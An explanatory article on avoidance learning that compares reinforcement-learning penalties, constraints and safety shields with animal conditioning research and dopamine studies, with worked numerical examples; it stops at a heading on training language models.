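# Penalties, constraints and avoidance learning in reinforcement-learning agents

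## Avoidance, penalties and constraints: the basic ideas

Avoidance learning is the process by which an animal or an artificial agent learns to act in ways that prevent some harm. Psychologists have studied it in dogs, rats and people since the early days of their field. Engineers face the same problem when they train a machine by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A delivery robot has to keep out of traffic and a drone has to stay within its permitted altitudes, so engineers have to give the learner an aversion, which is a standing tendency to keep away from the harm.

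An aversion can go wrong in several ways. It can fade while it is still needed, as when a robot that learned in its first week to keep off wet floors loses the lesson after months without slipping. It can be too broad, and a robot that refuses every floor after one slip is useless. It can also attach to a signal of the harm instead of the harm itself. If the designer uses a sensor to detect slips, the robot may learn to move in a way that does not trip the sensor, and go on slipping. Animals often learn to avoid a danger from very few experiences, but they may go on avoiding it long after it has gone.

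### Reinforcement learning in outline

At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a robot, perhaps its position and battery charge), chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number, positive for good events and negative for bad ones. A penalty is a negative reward for doing something unwanted. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy can be partly random, so that in a given state the agent chooses one action 90% of the time and another the other 10%.

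What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Designers usually count later rewards for less, by multiplying each one by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Discounting can greatly reduce the weight an agent gives to distant harm. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a ten-step delay shrinks a penalty of 100 to about 35, so the agent may take a modest reward now even if it leads to an accident later. With γ at 0.99, the same penalty still counts for about 90.

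The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its current policy. This often differs from the reward in that state. Standing at the top of a staircase does a wheeled robot no damage, so the reward there is zero. The value is low if the robot tends to roll over the edge, but not if it always turns round in time.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that state values alone do not determine which action to take. Many methods therefore learn a value for each action in each state, which is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. The agent can then pick the action with the highest value.

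Agents have to learn their values from experience. The simplest form of temporal-difference learning corrects the value of a state after every single step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the current estimate for the state the agent just left, r is the reward it received on the way, s′ is the state it reached, and α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The quantity in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent expected and what it then received or came to expect.

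Suppose a robot at the top of a ramp estimates the value of that state as 4. It rolls down, hits a wall, takes a penalty of 5 and ends up in a state with a value of 2. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the prediction error is −5 + 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −7.2, so the value of the ramp drops from 4 to 3.28. The drop from one collision is small, but it also affects earlier states. The next time the robot comes along the corridor to the ramp, it reaches a state with a lower value than before, which lowers the corridor's value too, without a second collision.

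The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this kind of early correction with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip home. Five minutes later the commuter reaches the car, sees rain and now expects another 35 minutes. The new estimate for the whole trip is 40 minutes, so the commuter can raise the first estimate by ten minutes immediately, without waiting to get home (the trip takes 43 minutes in the end). This helps a learner that has to avoid harm, because it can learn to treat a state as bad when the state leads towards danger, without having the accident every time.

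Many agents have two parts. The critic learns the values and computes the prediction error, and the actor chooses the actions. The same prediction error trains both parts. A positive error makes the actor more likely to repeat the action it just took in that state, and a negative error makes it less likely to. This assumes that the agent keeps trying its actions. If it stops taking an action altogether, it receives no more prediction errors about that action, so its last estimate stays the same even if it is wrong.

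### The vocabulary of conditioning

Psychologists distinguish Pavlovian from instrumental learning about harm, a distinction that roughly matches the one between critic and actor. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome, which occurs whatever the animal does. If a tone regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye, for example, a rabbit starts to close its eyelid at the tone. This reaction is innate, but the tone is a new trigger for it. In instrumental learning, an animal learns what its own actions bring about.

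Both kinds of learning are at work in the shuttle box, a standard apparatus with two chambers and a floor that can deliver shocks. A tone warns of a shock, and the animal can prevent it by moving to the other chamber. According to the review *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, rodents early in training mostly freeze at the tone, a Pavlovian reaction that does nothing to prevent the shock, and only gradually start to cross over. *Safety out of control*, a review of the brain chemical dopamine and its role in defence, describes a worse case. Each time squirrel monkeys pulled at their leash, the next shock came sooner, but the shocks themselves made them pull, and they seemed unable to stop.

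Punishment and negative reinforcement are also often confused. Punishment makes a behaviour less frequent by following it with something unpleasant. Negative reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent because the behaviour removes or prevents something unpleasant, and "negative" refers to this removal. A negative reward in reinforcement learning is therefore a punishment rather than negative reinforcement.

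*Understanding health behavior change by motivation and reward mechanisms* pairs punishment with passive avoidance and negative reinforcement with active avoidance. Passive avoidance means refraining from an action or a place that leads to harm, and active avoidance means doing something that prevents harm. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidance learning*, describe the usual laboratory version of each. In the passive version the experimenter puts a rat in a brightly lit compartment with a door to a dark one. Rats prefer the dark, so the rat goes through, and there it gets a shock. On later occasions it often stays in the light. In the active version a light comes on that a dog has learned to associate with shock, and the dog jumps a barrier before the shock arrives. (A dog that jumps once the shock has started is escaping, which Krypotos and colleagues treat as a distinct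 kind of defence.)

Anyone who builds an agent should know whether the task calls for passive or active avoidance, because an agent can solve passive avoidance perfectly by doing nothing. For example, a robot can avoid falling down the stairs by never moving. Active avoidance requires action, such as braking for a pedestrian or reaching a charger before the battery dies.

A punished animal may stop responding because it connects its response with the unpleasant consequence, or because it connects nearby things with that consequence and withdraws from them, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*. Watching the animal stop does not reveal which it has learned. A rat that no longer presses a lever may have learned something about pressing, or it may be avoiding that corner of the cage. Avoiding the corner affects more than lever pressing, because the rat can also miss whatever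 else is there.

Extinction is the decline of a learned response once the harm no longer occurs. If a buzzer that used to come before a shock sounds repeatedly without one, fear of the buzzer typically fades, but avoidance may not. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Solomon and colleagues taught dogs to jump a barrier at the sound of a buzzer, then turned the shock off for good and kept playing the buzzer. The dogs went on jumping long afterwards.

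Extinction is desirable only if the danger has passed. The robot's aversion should fade if the wet floor has dried, but not if the floor is still wet and the robot has been avoiding it for months. The robot has recorded no slips in either case, so it cannot tell from its own record whether the floor is still dangerous.

### Why avoidance is puzzling

When a dog avoids a shock by jumping, nothing happens after the jump. Animals normally receive no shocks, including when they scratch themselves or go to sleep, so it is unclear how the absence of a shock could strengthen jumping in particular. *Safety out of control* calls this the "problem of avoidance". Behaviourist psychologists had a further difficulty, because their principles did not allow them to explain behaviour by an event that had not occurred.

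The prediction error helps explain how an agent learns avoidance. When nothing happens, a reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward of zero, and the effect of that zero depends on what the agent expected. Suppose the buzzer has acquired a value of −10 and the far side of the barrier has a value of 0. The jump earns a reward of 0. Ignoring discounting, the prediction error is 0 + 0 − (−10) = +10, which makes the actor more likely to jump next time.

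People seem to learn from absences in a similar way. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* gives the example of a patient who bends a knee weeks after surgery, feels no pain, and learns that the movement is safe again. Willems, Van Oudenhove and Vervliet (2025), in *Omissions of threat trigger subjective relief and prediction error-like signaling*, report that when an expected threat does not arrive, people feel relief, and brain systems that process reward and salience produce signals resembling prediction errors.

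This answer is incomplete, though, because each successful jump also updates the critic. Under a policy of always jumping, the buzzer no longer leads to shock, so its value rises from −10 towards 0 and the prediction error shrinks. Eventually the error that trained the agent to jump disappears. The actor may keep the habit for a while, but nothing reinforces it, and if jumping takes any effort the habit should slowly weaken. Solomon's dogs kept jumping anyway, and psychologists have several competing theories of why.

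### Three ways to build in an aversion

The most direct method is to put a penalty in the reward. Each accident subtracts a fixed number, and the agent maximises its return as before. This is easy to implement and works with any learning algorithm. It also puts harm and benefit on one scale, so enough benefit will outweigh any amount of harm, and the agent's behaviour depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is too small, the agent will still cause accidents when doing so earns more reward overall. If it is too large, the agent may do best by not attempting the task.

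Alternatively the designer can record harm as a cost, kept separate from the reward, and set a limit on it. The agent then maximises reward subject to a constraint. Researchers usually state this as a constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. With a single cost it reads:

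maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return of the policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. If each accident has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and later costs are not discounted, then J_c(π) is the expected number of accidents per episode. A limit of 0.01 allows an average of one accident per hundred episodes. The designer chooses how much harm is tolerable and does not have to choose the size of the penalty for it. Many algorithms set the penalty automatically by subtracting the cost, multiplied by a weight called the multiplier, from the reward. They raise the multiplier while the cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below.

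A limit on average harm can still allow individual accidents, and some accidents are too serious to allow at all. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of robots whose motors must never exceed a certain torque, because exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware. Designers often enforce such requirements with a filter outside the learner that checks each action before it reaches the motors and replaces any that would be dangerous.

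Such a filter is one way to protect an agent during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers shields of this kind along with action masks, which remove forbidden actions from the agent's options, and recovery policies, which take over and steer the agent back to safety. For communication networks, it describes safety as "a design requirement rather than an optional penalty".

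An agent trained with penalties or constraints needs some accidents, real or simulated, to learn from. A protective filter can prevent accidents from the first trial, but an agent with a very good filter may never learn what the filter was preventing. Its own policy may then contain no aversion, so its safety depends on the filter staying in place. Designers combine these methods, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. For example, the multiplier on a constraint is in effect a penalty whose size the algorithm sets.

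### The two-route task

A small example with fixed numbers makes the methods easier to compare. On each trip a delivery robot has three options.

| Option | Reward for the trip | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | none |
| Take the long route | 6 | 1% |
| Take the short route | 10 | 5% |

An accident ends the trip, and the robot gets no reward. Each trip is an episode with a single choice, so the return is that trip's reward and discounting has no effect.

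The task currently has no penalty and no cost. If the robot has an accident, it loses only the reward of 6 or 10 it would have earned, while the person it runs into may lose much more. An aversion has to make up that difference without making the robot stay at the depot permanently.

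## How animals learn to avoid harm and why they keep avoiding it

Researchers began studying avoidance in the laboratory in the late 1930s to understand uncontrollable fear and anxiety. According to *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* (2016), a review of the subject's history, avoidance research fell out of favour by the mid-1980s and revived when neuroscientists made progress on how the brain learns fear. Much of the argument in between was about one theory, which is still the usual starting point.

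### Two-factor theory

Orval Mowrer proposed two-factor theory in the 1940s to explain what reinforces an avoidance response, given that nothing happens after it. Suppose a dog in a shuttle box hears a tone before each shock. The first factor is Pavlovian learning, through which the tone alone comes to frighten the dog after several pairings. The second is instrumental learning. The frightened dog moves about until it happens to cross the barrier, which turns the tone off or takes the dog away from it. The resulting drop in fear reinforces crossing.

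On this view the dog is really escaping from the tone. Crossing also prevents the shock, but Krypotos and colleagues explain that Mowrer regarded this as a by-product. This account suited behaviourists because the drop in fear is an actual event that comes right after the response.

The theory also influenced treatment. In exposure therapy, a patient with a phobia faces the feared thing repeatedly. Therapists have often continued an exposure until the fear subsided, reasoning that the relief of leaving while afraid would reinforce leaving. However, Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved about as much whether their fear was high or low when the exposure ended.

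### Avoidance without a warning, and avoidance without fear

Two-factor theory requires a warning signal that the animal can fear and escape from. In the 1950s Murray Sidman showed that rats can learn to avoid shocks even when no light or tone precedes them. On a typical schedule, a rat gets a shock every 5 seconds until it presses a lever, and each press postpones the next shock by 20 seconds, so a rat that presses often enough never gets a shock.

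Defenders of the theory replied that the passage of time can serve as a warning. Eighteen seconds after a press, a shock is close, so the rat is afraid. Pressing again postpones the shock, and the fear drops. In the 1960s, an experiment by Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline made this reply harder to sustain. Shocks came at irregular moments, and pressing only reduced their frequency for a while. A shock could come immediately after a press, so the time since the last press was a poor guide to danger. The rats still learned to press, and Herrnstein argued that the reduction in shocks was the reinforcement.

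Oxford University Press lists this result among the main challenges to two-factor theory. It also gives the usual response that timing can still act as a conditioned cue, and that "fear" should mean an internal state or expectancy instead of visible signs of fear. This response keeps the theory viable but makes it harder to test, because an experimenter can then directly observe neither the warning nor the fear.

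The other difficulty is that avoidance continues after fear has faded. Solomon's dogs kept jumping at the buzzer long after the shocks had stopped, but they did not look frightened. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* (Oleson and Cheer, 2013) quotes Solomon's remark that they "learn to relax" and describes a more objective test by Leon Kamin and colleagues. Kamin's group first trained rats to press a lever for food, then trained them to avoid shock in a shuttle box for 1, 3, 9 or 27 trials. Afterwards, they played the shuttle-box warning while the rats were pressing for food. A frightened rat stops pressing, so the drop in pressing measures its fear of the warning. The warning disrupted pressing less in the rats with 27 avoidance trials than in those with fewer. If fear drives avoidance, the rats with the most training should have been the worst at avoiding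 shock.

### The actor-critic account

Myers, Smith and colleagues (2014) point out in *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* that reinforcement-learning models with an actor and a critic keep much of Mowrer's idea. The low value that the critic gives the warning corresponds to the dog's fear of the tone. The important difference is that the actor stores what it has learned separately, so the jump can persist even as the critic's negative response to the warning fades.

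Suppose the warning starts with a value of −1 and the far side of the barrier has a value of 0. The first jump then produces a prediction error of +1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic raises the warning's value to −0.9, and the actor uses a tenth of the same error to raise the strength of jumping from 0 to 0.1. The next jump produces an error of +0.9, and the error keeps shrinking with each further jump.

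| Jump | Warning's value before the jump | Prediction error | Strength of jumping afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0.10 |
| 5th | −0.66 | +0.66 | 0.41 |
| 10th | −0.39 | +0.39 | 0.65 |
| 20th | −0.14 | +0.14 | 0.88 |
| 40th | −0.02 | +0.02 | 0.99 |

The strength of jumping levels off near 1 as the errors vanish, and it stays there because only a negative error would weaken it and none occur. By the fortieth jump, the warning has almost no negative value left and the habit is about as strong as it will get. Kamin's group saw this same pattern in rats, and fear isn't needed to keep the habit going.

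Turning off the shock does not change this calculation, because the animal always jumps before the shock would have come. In this form, the model predicts that the animal will keep jumping forever, but real animals usually stop eventually.

### Why extinction takes so long

Jumping takes effort, so suppose each jump gives a reward of −0.1. The critic's prediction comes to include this penalty, so the effort does not keep weakening the habit. The warning's value settles at −0.1 instead of 0, and from then on a jump produces an error of −0.1 + 0 − (−0.1) = 0. The habit weakens only if the animal discovers that it could have stayed put without a penalty.

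The animal can discover this when it fails to jump in time. Suppose that staying leads to a later moment in the warning, just before the shock is due, and that this moment also has a value of −1. Moving there from a state worth −0.1 produces an error of −0.9, which makes the actor less likely to stay next time. Because the shock is off, nothing happens next, and the critic raises the value of the late warning to −0.9. The lapse therefore slightly reduces the danger the critic predicts, but also makes another lapse less likely.

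Staying becomes better than jumping only once the value of the late warning rises above −0.1, which takes 22 visits. An animal that stays on one trial in ten would need about 220 trials to make that many visits, and one that stays on one in twenty would need about 440.

Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, describe an experiment in which rodents received a shock about ten seconds after a light came on and could do nothing about it. The experimenters then gave them a way to jump to safety and switched the shocks off at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner, even though there was no longer a shock to avoid. It took 270 shock-free trials before they stayed in the old compartment past the time when the shock used to arrive.

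The numbers in the example above are arbitrary, so the close match means little, but the mechanism is the same as in Moutoussis and colleagues' temporal-difference model. Their simulated animal jumps so early that it rarely experiences the later moments of the warning, so those moments keep their negative values. This is a case of sampling asymmetry, the bias that arises when a learner stops trying options that once turned out badly. Occasionally the animal jumps late and nothing happens, so it gradually jumps later and finally stops jumping.

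The speed of extinction also depends on the learner. In the example, halving the critic's learning rate to 0.05 raises the number of visits needed from 22 to 45. Myers and colleagues similarly found that the critic's learning rate mainly affected how fast avoidance extinguished in their model, where the reward was −4 for a shock and −0.2 for a lever press. They were modelling Wistar-Kyoto rats, an inbred strain used to study vulnerability to anxiety. These rats learn to avoid faster than ordinary laboratory rats and are slower to stop when the shocks end. To reproduce this, the researchers had to change three settings: the critic's learning rate, the tendency to explore new actions and the tendency to repeat old ones.

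Ordinary rats also avoid less at the start of each session than they did at the end of the previous one, an effect known as warm-up. Wistar-Kyoto rats do not show warm-up, and Myers and colleagues suggest that this may contribute to their slow extinction. The suggestion makes sense given the arithmetic above, since a rat that responds perfectly from the first trial has fewer chances to find out that the shock is off.

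One way to speed up extinction is to stop the animal from avoiding. Moutoussis and colleagues simulated this by removing the option to jump and leaving the shock off. This only had to shrink the negative values enough for the simulated animal to start lingering, after which it unlearned the rest of its fear through ordinary experience. In *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety*, Macdonald, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with mice, putting a transparent barrier across the shuttle box and playing the warning without shock. When they removed the barrier, still without shock, the mice avoided about half as much as before. Avoidance recovered when the shocks came back.

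It is less clear that any of this explains avoidance in people with anxiety disorders, which often does not fade by itself. Moutoussis and colleagues argue that avoidance can slow the correction of a false belief but cannot make the belief stronger. Their example is a woman with social anxiety who expects ridicule if she enters a coffee shop. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that coffee shops are safe, and thinks that if they are not, half of her visits will go badly. After one uneventful visit, Bayes' rule raises the chance that they are safe to

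0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

Every uneventful visit should raise the figure, so her fear should decline, if only slowly. Some people's fear grows instead, and Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that this is because these people treat an uneventful visit as a near miss, and so as further evidence of danger.

In *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, a review of the current evidence, Badarnee, Wen and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, which they describe as speculative. They argue that in patients, the relief that follows avoidance does not seem to wear off with repetition. Patients continue to be surprised by the absence of harm, and this keeps reinforcing avoidance until it becomes a strong habit. They also make the simpler point that if avoidance has no downside, there is little reason to check whether the threat is still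 real.

### Safety signals

The models so far treat the far side of the barrier as neutral, but animals may find safety attractive in itself. That would give them a reason to keep avoiding even when they have no fear left to reduce. A safety signal is a cue that follows the avoidance response and predicts a period without harm.

In *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014) tested whether rats would work for a safety signal. They gave rats two levers that were equally good at preventing shock, but pressing one of them also produced a five-second sound. The rats pressed that lever more, and when the experimenters moved the sound to the other lever, their preference followed it (although the preference in that middle phase was not statistically significant on its own). They preferred the lever with the sound even when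 the shocks were off, with response rates of 1.2 on that lever and 0.6 on the other, measured on a square-root scale. Since both levers prevented shock equally well, the sound itself must have been reinforcing.

It is less clear whether rats press to get the signal or out of habit. Fernando and colleagues played the sound to rats under morphine to make it more attractive. Later, with no drug and no shocks, these rats pressed more than a control group, but only while their presses produced the sound. In a test that began with ten minutes of silence, they pressed no more than the controls until the sound returned. A rat that wanted the sound and knew how to get it should have pressed more from the start, so Fernando and colleagues conclude that the signal reinforces a habit.

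Badarnee and colleagues cite shuttle-box experiments that only partly fit this. Making the safety signal less valuable impaired avoidance after moderate training but not after extended training. This suggests that avoidance starts as a means to safety and later becomes a habit. Differences in the task and the amount of training may explain the disagreement, but nobody has settled the question.

*Safety out of control* also discusses a theoretical problem with treating safety as a reward. If reaching safety is good, and danger predicts that the animal will soon reach safety, danger might become attractive too, and the animal would seek it out. The review suggests that an opposing signal in the brain keeps the overall value of danger negative, while dopamine carries the positive part of the prediction. Designers of artificial agents face the same problem. An agent that gets a bonus of 1 every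 time it returns to safety, and no penalty for leaving, can keep increasing its total reward by going in and out of danger.

### Dopamine during avoidance

When an animal receives an unexpected reward, dopamine neurons fire in a short burst that resembles a positive prediction error. If the actor-critic account of avoidance is right, a similar burst should occur when an animal avoids harm. Most researchers have looked for it in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain with two main parts, the core and the shell.

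Dopamine seems to respond to the absence of harm. In *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli*, published in December 2025, seven mice heard a tone followed by a shock 11 times. The next day the researchers left out the shock on 20% of trials, and dopamine in the core rose on those trials. The mice had done nothing to prevent the shock, so its omission alone was enough to raise dopamine.

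Oleson and Cheer recorded dopamine in rats that could press a lever during a two-second warning light to avoid a shock. Dopamine in the core rose during the light on trials when the rat went on to avoid the shock, and fell on trials when it failed. It also rose during the tone that signalled safety, whether the rat had avoided the shock or only escaped it. Oleson and Cheer infer that a warning first predicts shock and suppresses dopamine, but with practice comes to predict safety and promote action. In the worked example above, the warning's value only rises back to zero, so its onset should never raise dopamine. The observed rise would make sense if safety had a positive value of its own.

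*Region-specific nucleus accumbens dopamine signals encode distinct aspects of avoidance learning* (2025) recorded dopamine in mice from their first trials until they were experts. The core and part of the shell responded in opposite directions to early shocks. The shell's responses then faded, while the core's grew stronger and were clearest in expert mice. The study's interpretation is that the shell helps the mouse learn that the cue matters, and that the core carries the prediction errors that consolidate avoidance. When the shock became unavoidable, both patterns returned to what they had been earlier in training (Northwestern University, *How dopamine helps us learn to avoid bad outcomes*, 2025), so neither was a fixed reaction to the cue.

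Macdonald and colleagues found that dopamine release at the moment of safety tended to grow over five days of training, though with only six mice the change across days was not statistically significant. If the increase is real, it is hard to explain with the simplest actor-critic model, in which the error at safety should shrink once the animal avoids reliably. They also used light to silence an input to the accumbens from the thalamus, a relay region in the middle of the brain, immediately after each successful avoidance. These mice became worse at avoiding than the controls and were still worse on a later day without silencing. A reinforcement-learning model fitted their behaviour best with a lower value for safety and no clear change in how fast they learned. In another version of the task, mice had to run to avoid a puff of air, and with the input silenced they gave up sooner as the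 required effort increased.

However, when the same group silenced the input on only one side of the brain, dopamine release at safety fell but the mice avoided as well as before. One intact side may have been enough, but it is unclear how much of the effect on behaviour depends on dopamine.

Chow, Pilz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement*, got a quite different result from nine trained rats. Core dopamine dipped when the warning began and again when the lever appeared, and it stayed roughly level before and after the press that prevented the shock. Three earlier studies of rats pressing levers to avoid shock had reported increases. One difference is that the warning tone in this experiment lasted 19 seconds before the lever came out, whereas Oleson and Cheer's rats had the lever as soon as the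 light came on. The rats' inability to act on the tone at first might explain the first dip, but not the second.

Other researchers question the whole framework. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value* concludes that dopamine in the accumbens core does not behave as a prediction error for unpleasant events. *Role of the Nucleus Accumbens in Signaled Avoidance Actions* finds that the accumbens is active during avoidance but that animals can avoid without it, although Oleson and Cheer cite experiments in which blocking its dopamine receptors impaired avoidance. It is fairly safe to say that the brain can register the absence of an expected harm as a good outcome, but whether it uses this signal as an actor-critic agent would is still disputed.

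### Built-in defence reactions

All of these theories assume that the animal survives long enough to learn. Robert Bolles objected in 1970 that this is often false in the wild, because an animal's first encounter with a predator may kill it. He argued that animals therefore have innate, species-specific defence reactions, mainly fleeing, freezing and fighting. For example, a mouse does not have to learn to run from a hawk. In *Dopaminergic encoding of future defensive actions in the mouse nucleus accumbens*, mice fled to shelter 74.4% of the time when they saw a dark disk expanding overhead, as if something were swooping down on them. A light grey disk on a black background did not make them flee.

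Bolles also used these reactions to explain why some avoidance responses are much easier to teach than others. Rats naturally defend themselves by running away, not by pressing levers. Recent experiments illustrate the difference, though only loosely because their species and procedures differ. The seven mice in which Macdonald and colleagues recorded thalamic activity had to run to the other side of a box, and together they made 44 successful avoidances on the first day and 176 on the third. Chow and colleagues needed 14 sessions of 30 trials to teach rats to press a lever to stop a shock, and at first had to confine them near the lever. After ten more sessions in which the rats could also avoid the shock, they still escaped it about as often as they avoided it.

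Built-in reactions can also interfere with avoidance. When Oleson and Cheer's rats failed to avoid the shock, they had typically hesitated at the warning, apparently freezing, instead of pressing the lever. Badarnee and colleagues describe rats that avoid poorly because they freeze too much. Damaging the central amygdala, a small region that helps produce freezing, allowed these rats to avoid but had no effect on rats that already avoided well. So the poor avoiders may not have had trouble learning the response. Lloyd and Dayan (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Pavlovian-instrumental interactions in active avoidance*, using a computational model in which instrumental learning accounts for good avoidance and interference from Pavlovian reactions can explain poor avoidance.

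According to Badarnee and colleagues, an animal first learns that a cue predicts harm, then learns a useful action while other parts of the brain suppress freezing, and finally avoids out of habit. The freezing response remains, though, and can return abruptly if an experimenter blocks the avoidance response in a trained animal.

Pavlovian learning can obstruct avoidance, but it can also produce a tendency to avoid without any instrumental learning. Krypotos and colleagues showed people pictures of two shapes, one of which came with a shock. They then removed the electrodes and had the participants symbolically approach or avoid the shapes. Participants were faster when they had to avoid the shape that had come with shock and approach the other one than when they had to do the reverse. Avoiding had never benefited them in this experiment, so they cannot have learned it from its consequences.

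### Comparing animals with artificial agents

A single learning rate does not by itself produce the quick acquisition and slow extinction seen in animals. A critic with a learning rate of 0.1 needs 22 accidents to learn 90% of how bad a state is, and 22 safe visits to unlearn it. In the actor-critic account, extinction is slow because the animal makes so few safe visits. A designer could raise the learning rate so that an agent learns from one or two accidents, but the agent would then unlearn the danger after one or two visits that happen to be safe.

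People can also learn to avoid things that have never hurt them. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned to treat several arbitrary symbols as one group, then received shocks paired with one of them. Participants later pressed a button to avoid shock when they saw other symbols from the group, even though those symbols had never been paired with shock. Learning this way means a person doesn't have to experience every harm to avoid it, but if the grouping is wrong, they will avoid harmless things.

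Most agents start with no built-in reactions, so they may need many accidents to learn any defence. Designers can build one in, such as stopping whenever a sensor detects something unusual, but it may fail in the same way as freezing does in animals. Stopping could keep a robot from falling down a staircase, but it could also leave a robot in the path of a train on a level crossing.

Learned safety signals can help an agent when accidents are rare, because a signal such as arrival at a charging point can reinforce good behaviour much more often than accidents punish bad behaviour. But Fernando's rats kept working for the sound that signalled safety after the shocks had stopped, and an agent may likewise learn to produce its safety signal whether or not it is preventing any harm.

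## What a deep reinforcement-learning agent does with negative reward

A deep reinforcement-learning agent stores its values or its policy in a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The worked examples so far kept a separate number for each state, so changing one did not change the others. That is impractical for a robot with a camera, which may never see exactly the same image twice. A network can estimate the value of a new image, but every update changes weights that many states share, so one penalty can affect states far from the one where the agent received it.

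### How a penalty spreads through the values

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a common method of this kind. It learns a value Q for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the value of the action just taken towards a target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The second term is the value of the best action in the next state, s′, discounted by γ.

Suppose a robot rolls forward off the top stair and receives a penalty of 10. The value of rolling forward from the top stair falls towards −10. If the robot could have turned round there, for a value of 0, the highest action value at the top stair is still 0, so the penalty doesn't lower the value of approaching the stairs. If it was moving too fast to turn, every action at the top leads to −10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the value of the step before then falls towards −9, and the value of the one before that towards −8.1. The penalty keeps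 passing back until it reaches a state from which the robot can still avoid the fall.

A critic that learns the value of the agent's current policy has no maximum in its target, so it lowers the value of approaching the stairs whenever the robot tends to fall, even if the robot could have turned. Fear in animals looks more like this, since a rat early in training freezes at the tone even though it could cross to the other chamber.

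A penalty also lowers the estimated value of states that resemble the one where it occurred. For example, a robot might use a tiny network with two weights, one for shiny floors and one for wet floors, and value each floor by adding the weights that apply to it. Both weights start at 0. The robot slips on a wet, shiny floor and receives a penalty of 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight drops by 1. After many slips, each weight settles at −5, which gives wet, shiny floors the correct value of −10. But dry, shiny floors now have a value of −5, although the robot has never slipped on one.

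This spread is often useful, since a robot should not have to slip on every wet floor in a building to learn to avoid them. People generalise too, like the participants who avoided symbols they had learned to group with a symbol that had been paired with a shock. The researchers chose the groups in that experiment, but a large network's grouping depends on its weights, and the designer may not discover it until the robot avoids somewhere it should go, such as the lobby.

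### What a penalty does to a policy

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The agent keeps a preference score H for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e^H. After an action with return R, the scores change as follows:

- for the action taken: α(R − b)(1 − π)
- for every other action: −α(R − b)π

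Here π is the current probability of the action whose score is changing, α is the learning rate and b is a baseline, usually the average return so far. An outcome below the baseline lowers the score of the action taken and raises all the other scores.

In the two-route task, suppose the robot stays at the depot on 10% of trips, takes the long route on 30% and takes the short route on 60%. The designer has added a penalty of 3 for accidents, and returns have averaged 7. The robot takes the short route and has an accident, so its return is −3, which is 10 below the baseline of 7. The table shows the effect with α at 0.1. The last column shows the effect if the robot had stayed at the depot instead, for a return of 0.

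| Option | Probability before | After an accident on the short route | After staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10% | 12% | 4% |
| Long route | 30% | 44% | 28% |
| Short route | 60% | 44% | 68% |

The accident makes the short route less likely, and most of the lost probability goes to the long route. The long route gains more only because the robot already preferred it to staying. If those two starting probabilities had been swapped, the same accident would have raised the probability of staying to 44%. A penalty like this one makes an action less likely but gives the agent no information about which alternative is better.

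The last column shows the update after the robot stays. Staying is the safest option and caused no harm, but its return of 0 is below the robot's average of 7, so the update lowers its score. All the other scores rise, but the score of the short route, the most dangerous option, rises most. As a result, the short route becomes more likely and the long route becomes less likely, even though its score rose.

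A positive reward can also act as a punishment. A successful trip on the long route earns a reward of 6, which is below the average of 7, so it makes the long route less likely. The update depends only on the difference from this baseline, so harm has no special status. Harm does seem to have a special status in animals, because of their built-in defence reactions. A frightened rat tends to fall back on those reactions in place of the punished action, much as a policy-gradient agent falls back on whatever it already favoured.

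Negative updates can also keep an agent from settling too early. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to choose among three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. It began by choosing the worst one about 88% of the time. With a low baseline, most outcomes counted as better than expected, so the agent became more likely to repeat its last choice, and some of the 15 runs settled on the option worth 0.7. With a high baseline, most outcomes counted as worse than expected. The agent kept trying other options, and all 15 runs ended at the best one, though this can take longer. Trying a bad option did no damage in this experiment, but continued exploration may be less acceptable where a mistake can cause harm, such as near a staircase.

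### Training language models on wrong answers alone

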